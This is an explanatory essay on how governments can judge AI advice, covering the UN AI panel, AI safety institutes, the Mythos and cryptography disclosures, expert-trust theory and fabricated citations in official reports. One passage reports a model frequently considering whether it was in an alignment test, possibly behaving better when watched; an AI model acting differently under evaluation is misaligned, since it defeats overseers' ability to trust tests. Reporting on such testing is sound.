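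Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes a dispute over how independent of governments the UN's AI panel should be. The developing countries wanted a light channel through which governments could guide the panel, and more say over who sat on it. Rich countries opposed any such channel. Both positions are understandable, since a small state may fear that scientists will ignore its problems unless it can raise them, but any channel it uses will also be open to a large state that wants a finding removed.

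The rich countries largely got their way, but the governments agreed on little else, and the resolution they adopted doesn't explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. Britain's delegate asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the answer. At the launch, Bengio and Ressa defended keeping facts separate from preferences. Bengio said that mixing the two distorts the facts, and pointed to the political wrangling over the UN climate panel's summaries, which governments approve line by line.

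Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Ukraine nevertheless abstained in the vote because the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank.

Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. But four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can be shielded from the industry's influence while they are members. Other members have business ties too. Román Orús co-founded the company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba, though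 he now directs a research laboratory.

Including people from industry makes sense because companies produced 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, and a panel without anyone from them would know less. Four people also can't write the report alone. But because the panel works by broad agreement, a member could hold out for softer wording on a disputed point to protect their employer. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the report criticizes the companies. It says that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", which companies probably didn't want in a UN report. None of the members works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

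Readers can't easily check for such influence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report contains no declarations of the members' interests. It names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, set up by the founder of eBay) but doesn't state how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish its members' interests and the amounts and conditions of the donations, and to set up a committee that can exclude members from subjects where they have a conflict of interest. The panel could easily make disclosures like those in their own article, which states that Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel and that the site publishing the article receives money from Omidyar.

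Their best criticism is that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests, but takes many of its figures on what AI can do from developers or people close to them. The panel had little choice, since few other figures exist, but it could have marked the ones that nobody outside the companies had checked.

They also argue that the report puts catastrophic risk first because some prominent members study it. This seems overstated, since the report has separate chapters on human rights, children and languages, and describes machine translation that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. But the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its subjects, so nobody can settle the argument.

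Oweke writes that member states also didn't want the UN's digital office to run the panel's secretariat, because UN bodies lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at one another's expense. These bodies compete for AI work as donations shrink. Oweke is an insider, and the published record contains only hints of this rivalry. The digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway, and ITU and UNESCO staff acted as rapporteurs. One safeguard is that the people who help to draft and edit the panel's text answer to its members on content.

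Money is part of the reason for this. At a UN press conference, a South African journalist read out the resolution's request for support "within existing resources" and asked how an organisation that was running out of money would provide it (United Nations). Guterres replied that he was sure funding would be found, and the four donors then supplied it.

The public learned of another UN-backed body on AI, the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, on the day the panel reported. According to Common Dreams, its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and its members include the head of Amazon. Governments had made an effort to keep big companies away from the UN's scientific advice. The commission does a different job from the panel, but a minister who hears from both in Geneva may confuse the two.

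### A definition with no people in it

The UN's scientific panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio objects that this wording leaves out the people who build the systems. He compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD wrote of "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed" to work with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed", and the panel left it out again, along with any mention of objectives.

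The OECD had some reason for its change, because a model can pick up aims from its training data that nobody wrote down. The panel's wording has no legal force, and elsewhere in the report the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, a passage Salvaggio praises. His warning matters most to people drafting laws, because officials short of time borrow definitions, and a law built on this one would need a separate clause to establish who is responsible when a system goes wrong.

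Salvaggio also argues that warnings about AI's terrifying power are free advertising for the companies that sell it. Some probably are. They could still be true, but this is a good reason to want someone other than the seller to test them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Another group of scientists writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. The British government commissioned it after hosting the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio also chairs the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

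Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report* (2024), including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The independent experts together had full discretion over the content. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts. China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are among the countries that have sent advisers. The United States took part at first but declined to back the 2026 edition, Bengio told *Time* magazine.

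A country's nominee to Britain's AI safety report can comment on drafts, but a government can't veto a finding. The UN panel has a similar arrangement, and the main difference is who had a say in setting up the work. Britain chose the report's chair and pays for its staff, whereas any UN member could vote on the panel. Most African states had no adviser on the report.

The International AI Safety Report deals only with general-purpose AI and its risks, in much more detail than the UN panel's report, which also covers farming, schools, jobs and smaller languages. The first is more useful to an official who wants to understand how a model might help a hacker, and the second to one deciding whether to buy an AI tutor for schools.

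The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report aren't independent, though. They share a chair, and the panel repeatedly cites the report, including for the evidence dilemma. An official who finds the same warning in both should probably count it once.

### What AI safety institutes test

The staff of AI safety institutes, some of which are called AI security institutes, can test models directly, which neither group of scientists does. They check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether users can get it to break its safety rules, and whether it hides what it is doing.

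Britain's institute has built simulated computer networks for models to attack. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. With the same computing budget, a model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. The results show how fast the models were improving, which a test of one model would not. They don't show that a model could break into a real company's defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders.

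Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in late 2023. The American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have since created their own, and the EU's AI Office does similar work. Nearly all are in rich economies, with India the main exception.

In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed an international network, which later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is the only African member, and it joined without an institute of its own.

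Access to unreleased models depends on mostly voluntary agreements with the companies. The institute tests the model and tells the developer what it found, so that problems can be fixed before release. It may then publish a summary that leaves out details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. Close partners sometimes test together, as British and American staff did in late 2024, when they examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published their findings.

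Members of the network also run shared exercises, which can be more useful to a poorer country than a summary of others' results. In one exercise led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models with harmful requests in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Kenya took part, so its officials gained testing experience and a result for Kiswahili, which many Kenyans speak.

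Other states mostly receive what the institutes publish, including the summaries, the research papers and Inspect, a free program from the British institute for testing AI models. They don't normally get raw results, early warnings or a chance to try a model before release. The UN panel suggests building more national and regional institutes and lending technical staff to regulators. A regional institute would make sense for small states, but it would still have to persuade American companies to give it access to their models, and it would have less to offer them than Britain does.

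Even a well-equipped institute has trouble interpreting its test results. Britain tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 percent of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so Britain, the country with the most practice at testing, still can't be sure how Mythos behaves outside tests.

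### Who learned what about Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after talking to American officials about it. It restricted the release through Project Glasswing, and the launch partners it named were all American, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic described some flaws that developers had already fixed, but withheld those that were still unfixed.

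Britain's institute was allowed to test Mythos Preview and reported in April that the model had completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The British government therefore had its own evidence within days, although British banks were still waiting for access to the model at the end of May. Other governments could read the institute's summary, which was useful because the institute wasn't selling the model, but it didn't show whether their own banks' software was at risk.

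For most countries, the next official warning came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In a three-page statement on 22 June, the alliance's officials said they expected AI to transform hacking and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) found that the statement gave few details and mostly standard advice, such as repairing faulty software quickly and keeping systems off the internet where possible. The officials also urged defenders to use AI themselves.

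The five governments gave that advice in June, after the US Commerce Department had issued an export-control order earlier that month that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Tucker and colleagues note that the suspension was worldwide and lasted 18 days, and that officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion. Access returned on the night of June 30, a few hours before the UN panel published its report. A foreign bank that had followed the alliance's advice and relied on Mythos to look for weaknesses would have lost the tool while the five governments were urging it to act quickly.

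The UN panel then gave every government a two-page account of Mythos. It draws heavily on Anthropic's own announcement, and also on a post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had used the model to look for flaws. The account is clear, and a minister could read it in five minutes. But it came out almost three months after the announcement and contained little that a diligent official couldn't already have found online.

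A full public release in April would probably have left poorer countries worse off, since they have fewer people to repair software. The limited release was still unfair because Anthropic chose the recipients. It picked organisations whose software many people use, so foreign users also benefited from the repairs, but it had no duty to consider a country whose tax office runs on an old local program that nobody else uses.

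### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank payments, passwords, medical records and government messages. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

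Some governments had known for longer. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), in the cybersecurity news site *The Record*, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat either. An official in Nairobi or Bogotá could see that the NSA was in a hurry, but had to wait three days for a statement from the companies explaining why.

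The companies had good reasons for secrecy. Replacing the cryptography in a country's banks and ministries takes years, and a published method would help attackers immediately. Other laboratories would know where to look if they learned even the name of an algorithm. It was also reasonable for the two American companies to tell a government before the public, and their own was the obvious choice.

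A government outside this circle still has some cause for concern. The NSA protects American networks but also intercepts other countries' communications, and knowing about a weakness early would help with both. There is no sign that it has used this one, but in 2014 the American standards agency withdrew a random-number generator from its recommendations after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. A foreign ministry that remembers this may hesitate to adopt new standards that the same government recommends.

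The companies also gain from the announcement, because it advertises what their unreleased models can do. The announcement is more credible because two competitors made similar discoveries and a British agency confirmed them. But Britain learned about the discovery from the Americans, so these sources are not fully independent.

A few days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main new standards. They include a new attack on some lattice problems, and the company released the proofs in a form that a computer can check. Outside cryptographers then examined the attack and found that it didn't break the standards, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026). A university in any country can repeat that work, but nobody can do the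 same for the discovery that the companies announced on 5 December.

### What an outside government can verify for itself

A government with no institute and no briefing can check some of the claims about Mythos, because software repairs are often public. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox during 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. A competent programmer can compare the code before and after such a repair and see that the flaw was real. This confirms that the model finds serious weaknesses, but not that it could break into a well-defended bank.

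The software repairs are also the most useful thing for a government to check in its own country. Its national cybersecurity team can ask every bank, hospital and ministry whether it has installed them, without access to Mythos. The Five Eyes advice to repair software quickly is right even if the five governments exaggerated the danger.

Officials can test open-weight models directly. With Inspect and a rented computer, a small team could find out whether such a model will write a convincing mobile-money scam in the local language. The team would learn little about Mythos this way. But criminals can download the same open-weight model today, and no company can take it back, so the result may be more urgent to know in the short run.

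An outside government can check little about the newest closed models. It can try the public version once the company has released it in that country, but it can't examine the model's internal workings, learn what earlier versions did in testing, or tell whether the developer left out an unfavourable result. Britain's published tests are the best substitute, and a government could ask the British institute which results it had to leave out and whether the company saw the summary before it was published.

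The cryptographic weaknesses are harder still. No outsider can confirm which algorithms they affect, so a government can't work out whether its identity cards or its tax system is exposed. But it can list where its agencies use older cryptography, a slow job that no foreign adviser can do without its help. It can also ask each supplier when its product will support the new standards. Those standards came from an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries spent years attacking the candidates, so a government that distrusts the NSA can read the published attacks or ask a mathematician of its own.

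## How well can officials judge advice they cannot check?

An official can confirm that Firefox had the flaws Mythos found, because the repairs are public. She has to take most other claims about advanced AI on trust, along with much of what vendors, donors and think tanks tell her. Governments had the same problem with medicines and nuclear power long before AI, and philosophers and economists have worked out fairly precisely what someone can learn from an expert she can't check.

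### Trusting an expert without understanding the reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it themselves. A patient who believes that a quack remedy doesn't cure cancer has usually read none of the studies, but she has good reasons to think that her doctor has good reasons. Similarly, an official may believe that a model can break into computer networks because Britain's AI Security Institute tested it, and she trusts the institute because it has skilled staff and no model to sell.

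Hardwig thought that laypeople usually do worse by researching a question themselves than by relying on an expert. A layperson hasn't done the expert's inquiry, probably couldn't do it, and may not understand the results. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, she would end up with crude and untested beliefs. She can raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether they are any good, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her. By this reasoning, a minister who has read about AI for a weekend shouldn't overrule her adviser.

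He allowed an important exception. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and expose him. The exception often applies to AI, because many of the people who advise governments on it have a stake in the answer.

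Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. A consultant who tells a ministry how accurate a model is will often be repeating the developer's figure. Asking another expert about the consultant only lengthens the chain of people relying on one another. That chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, so an official can usefully ask who in it ran a test.

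Hardwig wrote that when experts disagree, a layperson must suspend belief or choose on some basis that she admits isn't rational. A minister can suspend belief, but she often can't put off the decision, because banks or hospitals will keep using the technology while she waits.

### Two advisers and five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001) was more hopeful, and in *Experts* he listed five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between two experts. Suppose a finance minister must decide whether banks may let AI agents move customers' money, and nobody on her staff can test an agent. A vendor's adviser tells her the risk is small. An adviser from a think tank whose main donor worries about catastrophic AI says that criminals will hijack the agents, and asks for a ban.

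The minister can start with the two advisers' arguments. Goldman separates statements that only specialists can assess from those anyone can. The minister can't judge whether a filter will stop instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email, but she can find out whether banks abroad have lost money this way and whether the contract requires the vendor to pay for such losses. She can also watch how the advisers argue. If the vendor's adviser answers every point and his opponent answers none, the vendor's adviser probably knows more, even though she can't assess the answers. But Goldman warns that quick, polished replies are a poor guide, because people can be coached, and a large company can afford the coaching. She could reduce that advantage by asking for the exchange in writing, with a week for each reply.

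Officials can also consider what other experts think. Suppose the minister thinks the agents are as likely to be safe as unsafe, and then an expert who is right 80 percent of the time calls them unsafe. She should now put the chance that they are unsafe at 80 percent. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the chance rises to 94 percent. If the second expert merely repeats the first, it stays at 80 percent, however many others do the same.

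Goldman proved that a second expert's opinion adds no evidence even if that expert follows the first only some of the time, provided he is just as likely to follow a wrong opinion as a right one. So a minister needs to know whether the second expert would have noticed a mistake. He might have run his own test, or looked hard for flaws in the first expert's reasoning and found none. Many advisers on AI do neither. Counting how many experts hold each view is even less useful when they are split fairly evenly, since the smaller group may be more reliable and more independent.

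Goldman treats qualifications as a kind of agreement too, because a university that awards a degree is vouching for what the student learned. A doctorate in machine learning is decent evidence that the vendor's adviser understands how agents work, but it is little evidence that the adviser understands bank fraud, which is half of the minister's question. Nobody licenses specialists in AI risk the way states license doctors.

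Officials can also consider the advisers' interests. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Part of that gap may exist because companies fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Of the minister's two advisers, the vendor wants to sell agents, and the think tank's next grant may depend on the danger seeming serious. The vendor's stake is probably larger and is certainly easier to see.

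Goldman was more worried about a bias that a whole field shares, because then the layperson has no unbiased expert to turn to. He suggested that researchers might routinely overstate their evidence to attract funding. In AI, optimists and pessimists both benefit when governments believe the technology is extremely powerful.

He thought track records might be the best evidence. A claim that only specialists can assess today may be one that anyone can check later, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. This method suits AI quite well because many claims about it can be checked within months. The minister can ask what each adviser said about agents a year ago, and have both write down what they expect in the next six months, such as how many banks will report thefts and how much they will lose. Numerical predictions are better than yes-or-no ones because they are harder to get right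 by luck. She should also count false alarms, because an adviser who always predicts trouble will sometimes be right. She can't learn much from a track record about a catastrophe that has never happened, and a new adviser may not have a track record.

Goldman called his own conclusion a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more doubtful that laypeople can reliably use such clues to reach a better justified judgement. That may well be right about belief, but the minister only needs a decision that is acceptable whichever adviser turns out to be correct. She could let agents move small sums up to a daily limit, make banks report every loss, and raise the limit if losses stay low. After a year of these reports, she would also know more than either adviser could have told her at the start.

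### What a known bias costs

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why an official who knows her adviser's bias can't simply correct for it. If a vendor always plays down the risk a little, for example, she can't just add a little back.

In one model of advice, one person has information and another must act on what the first one says. Suppose the risk of an AI system lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The government wants the strictness of its response to match the risk, so a risk of 0.6 calls for a response of 0.6. The adviser knows the risk exactly and always wants a response 0.1 lower, perhaps because strict rules reduce his employer's sales. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted. The adviser faces no direct penalty for what he says, and the government can't check it.

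If the government believed the adviser's exact figures, he would report 0.5 when the risk was 0.6 to get the response he wanted. The government would learn to add 0.1. He would then report 0.4, the government would add 0.2, and before long it could learn nothing about the risk from his figures.

The government can still believe vaguer statements. Suppose the adviser says only "above 0.7" or "below 0.7", and the government responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.85 or 0.35. When the risk is exactly 0.7, the adviser wants a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so he doesn't care which he says. At any higher risk he prefers 0.85 and at any lower risk he prefers 0.35, so he has no reason to lie.

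The dividing line has to be at 0.7. If it were at 0.5, the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. An adviser who knew that the risk was 0.55 would want a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so he would say "below" even though the risk was above the line.

Without advice, the government's best response is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, the error falls to (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. The advice helps, but the government can't eliminate the error even though it knows exactly how biased the adviser is.

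An adviser with a smaller bias can credibly make finer distinctions. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, Dean (2017) shows that an adviser can credibly use *p* different messages only if the bias is smaller than 1 divided by 2*p*(*p* − 1). The bias must therefore be below 0.25 for two messages and below about 0.083 for three. The table applies this rule to several sizes of bias.

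| How much lower a response the adviser wants | Most messages he can credibly use | Dividing lines | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure | None needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

In the last row the adviser would always call the risk low, so the government learns nothing and might as well not ask.

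These are also the best cases. Dean points out that there is always another stable outcome in which the adviser says whatever he likes and the government ignores him. If a ministry has decided that every vendor lies, its vendors have no reason to be honest with it.

When the adviser with a bias of 0.1 warns of high risk, the government knows that the risk is between 0.7 and 1, but when he says the risk is low, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. So an official should learn more from a vendor who admits a danger than from one who denies it.

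The adviser loses too. His expected loss with the two messages is about 0.041. If he could commit to telling the exact truth, the response would always be 0.1 higher than he wanted, but his loss would be only 0.01. A company that complains that officials don't believe it therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders test its products and publish the results.

Real advisers may be more honest than the one in this model, because most of them meet the same officials again and some can lose a contract or a reputation if a lie comes out. But they may not know the true risk. The government in the model also knows which way its adviser leans, which isn't always clear with AI. A company that warns about its own AI model may be inviting rules that will hurt it, or it may expect to gain from the warning. If it expects to gain, the warning doesn't deserve the extra credit that an admission against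 its own interest would.

### What a second adviser adds

Suppose the government also asks a second adviser, who always wants a response 0.1 higher than the government does, and hears each adviser separately. If the first adviser says only whether the risk is above 0.8, and the second says only whether it is below 0.2, neither gains by lying. The government responds with 0.9 if told the risk is above 0.8, 0.1 if told it is below 0.2, and 0.5 otherwise. Its expected squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.019.

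A second adviser who also wanted a response 0.1 lower could not support a three-way division like this one. A ministry that already has a cloud company's advice would therefore learn more from a consumer group or trade union that knows the subject than from another cloud company.

However, each adviser reveals less than he would alone, even though the government learns more from the two together. On his own, the first adviser gave a warning whenever the risk was above 0.7. Now he warns only when it is above 0.8, because the government's response to his silence has risen from 0.35 to 0.5, which he can tolerate up to a higher level of risk.

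The gain from consulting two advisers also depends on both knowing the truth. If neither has tested the system, the minister has two opinions with different slants, and the truth may not lie between them.

### How officials respond to evidence

Experiments on how officials use evidence are partly encouraging. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, they offered mayors the results of policy evaluations. The mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs when they saw them. They also valued studies with larger samples more, a sensible rule that can be applied without knowing statistics.

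In the other experiment, the researchers invited some of the mayors to a session at the annual convention of Brazil's municipalities. The session covered letters that remind people to pay their taxes, a cheap policy supported by good evidence, and the mayors left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the information had raised the probability that a municipality was sending such letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33 percent increase, which implies that about three in ten municipalities would have sent the letters anyway.

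That is a big effect for one session and a leaflet, and it is worrying because others also run sessions for officials. The researchers had picked a policy that worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mayors would have resisted an equally confident talk about a product that didn't work. The mayors also gave as much weight to studies from rich countries as to studies from poor ones. That may do little harm with reminder letters, but AI tools often perform differently across countries and languages.

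For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in which policymakers, development staff and researchers saw the results of programme evaluations. Before seeing the results, the policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than the other groups and were more confident in those expectations, although they said they knew the programmes less well.

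The participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad news. They also gave too little weight to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. Vivalt's *Variance neglect* describes these as the two biases the experiments were designed to test.

Both biases would help a vendor. Vendors mostly present good news, and much of it comes from small pilots. A screening tool that catches 18 of 20 sick patients has a success rate of 90 percent, but with so few patients the true rate could easily be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. If it caught 1,800 of 2,000, the range would be about 89 to 91 percent. The Brazilian mayors did notice the size of a study, so perhaps officials do better when they compare studies side by side than when they see one result with a range printed after it. If so, a ministry could ask every vendor to give the number of cases next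 to each percentage.

Neither experiment was about AI, and neither involved an adviser who wanted to mislead. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) studied such advisers in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who got a much better look sent them suggested figures. The guessers and some advisers earned more for accurate guesses, but other advisers earned more when the guess was high. The researchers told only some guessers about this.

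Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed to the guessers suggested about $24. The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little. Their guesses were higher and less accurate than those of people who didn't know, so the disclosure left the guessers worse off and the advisers better off.

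The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel that a warning has made it fair to exaggerate.

The participants were students who played for small sums and would not meet again, so a consultant with a reputation to protect might behave better. Disclosure can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that advisers who could turn down the tempting payment did so more often when they had to disclose it. Officials should still ask for declarations of interest, but naming a paper's donor doesn't make the paper safe to rely on. The reader has to work out how much to discount it, and will probably discount it too little.

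### South Africa's invented references

On 10 April 2026 South Africa published a draft national AI policy that proposed a national AI commission and an insurance fund for harms caused by AI. The department in charge called the draft a work in progress that would need long consultation with local and international experts, according to UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The public had until 10 June to comment (Fasken, 2026).

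South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy on 26 April, after 16 days, because the news outlet News24 had found that several of the academic sources it cited didn't exist. He said the most likely explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). He admitted that his department had missed the fabrications and told reporters, "It's a major embarrassment" (Semafor, *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources*, 2026). ITWeb reported that a notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June formally withdrew the whole document.

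*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African research institute SAIIA, counts at least six false references among 67. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at 10 percent or more, which would mean at least seven. The institute also says that the department used generative AI to draft the policy itself, and Moloto's *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (2026) repeats this as fact. The minister's explanation covered only the citations. The false references make it likely that AI also helped with the text, but they don't show how much, and a person could have written every paragraph and then asked a chatbot for sources.

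The invented sources show that nobody in the department had read them. If they didn't inform the policy, the public still doesn't know what did. The invented sources don't make an AI commission a bad idea, though, and SAIIA thought much of the policy was sound.

South Africa has universities, law firms and research centres that work on AI, so the government had experts it could ask. Journalists found the problem by looking up the references, which took no knowledge of AI. They could do this because the government had published the draft with its sources, which many governments don't do with the advice they receive.

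A ministry that pays a consultancy can have the same problem. In 2025, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, Deloitte's Australian arm reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the review, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist, including a book supposedly written by a colleague of his. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool, and agreed to refund the last instalment, the Associated Press reported. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

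A few weeks later, journalists in Canada found citations of non-existent papers in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte stood by its conclusions there too. It may have been right both times, but a client pays a consultancy partly so that it doesn't have to check the sources itself. In Australia, the need for a check came to light only because an outsider happened to have the right colleague.

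### Checks that need no technical knowledge

An official who spent an afternoon checking references would probably have caught the South African errors. Six of the 67 references were false, so looking up ten at random would have given her a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and looking up twenty would have given her an 89 percent chance. Looking up all 67 at five minutes each would have taken less than six hours.

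Checking that cited papers exist catches carelessness much better than bias. A biased adviser with money and skill will cite real papers, but only those that support one side. Checking whether a paper supports the adviser's claim takes longer, though reading the summaries of the three sources most important to the argument would often be enough. Officials can also do other checks without technical expertise if they are persistent.

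| Check | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a sample of the references | Invented or misused sources | Real sources from one side only |
| Ask who paid for the advice, and who funds the payer | Conflicts of interest | Honest mistakes |
| Ask who first measured each important figure, and on how many cases | Several advisers who rely on one test | Whether it was a good test |
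| Ask for a dated forecast in numbers | Who tends to be right, after a few rounds | Rare disasters |
| Ring a customer whom the vendor didn't suggest | Faults, late fees, poor support | Trouble that only local conditions cause |
| Ask when the adviser last told a government not to buy | An adviser who always recommends the same thing | A well-rehearsed answer |

Officials can often learn more by asking a vendor to risk money on its claim than by asking it questions. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser can shade the truth because misleading advice carries no direct penalty. A false claim is harder to make if the vendor loses money when it fails. If a vendor says that its software catches 90 percent of tuberculosis cases, the ministry can offer to pay part of the price only after a trial in its own clinics confirms the figure. A vendor that believes its figure should accept, perhaps for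 a slightly higher price. A refusal doesn't prove that the vendor is lying, since a small firm may not be able to wait for the money. The ministry would still need doctors for the trial, but it wouldn't need anyone who understands the software.

The forecasts are the easiest check to neglect, because nobody is there to follow up when they come due. A clerk could fix that by keeping a calendar of the due dates. After two or three years, the ministry would have a record of which advisers were right about its own country, which it couldn't buy from anyone.

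Hardwig's warning applies to all of these. They help an official decide how far to trust an adviser, but she should not use them to settle whether an AI system is dangerous. He also observed that people can choose some subjects in which to stop depending on experts, but can't do so in every subject. A ministry with two specialists might choose one subject, such as how well chatbots handle its main language, and learn it properly.

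### Can a chatbot be the second adviser?

Many officials already have a chatbot on their computers, which gives them a cheap second opinion. It can explain a contract clause in plain words, summarise a 200-page report and answer a question that a deputy minister is too embarrassed to ask in a meeting. Current models do these tasks very well, which is a real help to an office of two people.

A chatbot may not be an independent adviser on AI, because the first adviser may have used one too. If a consultant drafted the advice with a chatbot and the ministry checks it with the same one, the chatbot is close to Goldman's expert who repeats another expert. Using a different company's chatbot helps less than officials might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models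 gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models made especially similar errors. Models have improved since then, but agreement between two of them is still weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

A company that sells AI to governments trained the chatbot and decided how it should answer questions about AI, so the chatbot's advice may also be biased. It won't necessarily recommend its maker's products, and an official could test this by asking several chatbots to compare the same three offers with the names removed. But she can't see how the company shaped the answers, so she still doesn't know how biased the advice is.

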